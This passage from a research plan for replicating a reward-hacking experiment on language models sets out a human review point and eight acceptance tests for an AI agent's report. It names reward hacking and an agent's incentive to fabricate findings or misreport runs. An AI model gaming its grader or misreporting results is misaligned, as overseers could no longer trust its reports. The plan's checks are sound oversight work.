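The best time for a person to review the experiment is after two pilot runs, one with the flawed reward and one with the corrected reward. The pilots use 24 GPU-hours, or about $165, which is already in the budget. By then the prompt, the data, both graders and the counting script exist, so most hidden mistakes can already be found. The person reads about 30 answers from each pilot and decides whether the main runs may start.

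In a replication the method is fixed, so a person's judgement is more useful before the main runs, when one correction applies to all 15. In the forked runs, the useful instruction came in the middle of training, but the method was not fixed.

### Acceptance tests for the report

The tests should check whether the experiment was sound, not whether it found reward hacking. Otherwise, the agent has a reason to produce it.

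1. The report lists every run, including crashed and discarded ones, and the GPU-hours add up to the rental bill.
2. A comparison of the code shows that the flawed and corrected conditions differ only in the grader, and the grader's checksums haven't changed since the pilots.
3. Both graders still give the expected rewards to the four handwritten answers.
4. The untrained model hacks or tries to in fewer than ten of 2,380 answers (ten for each test problem). At the published rate, the expected number is two.
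5. A person retests one model per condition with a clean copy of the code, and the hacking rates agree with the report to within about three points.
6. A person reads 50 randomly chosen answers that the agent labelled as hacks and finds no wrong labels. Even then, up to about 6% of the labels could be wrong.
7. On the problems with wrong hidden tests, the untrained model and the models from the corrected reward pass almost none.
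8. The report gives each seed's result, separates hacks from honest solutions that replaced the tests, and applies the four-out-of-five rule from the original plan. If three flawed runs hacked, the report says that the replication was inconclusive.
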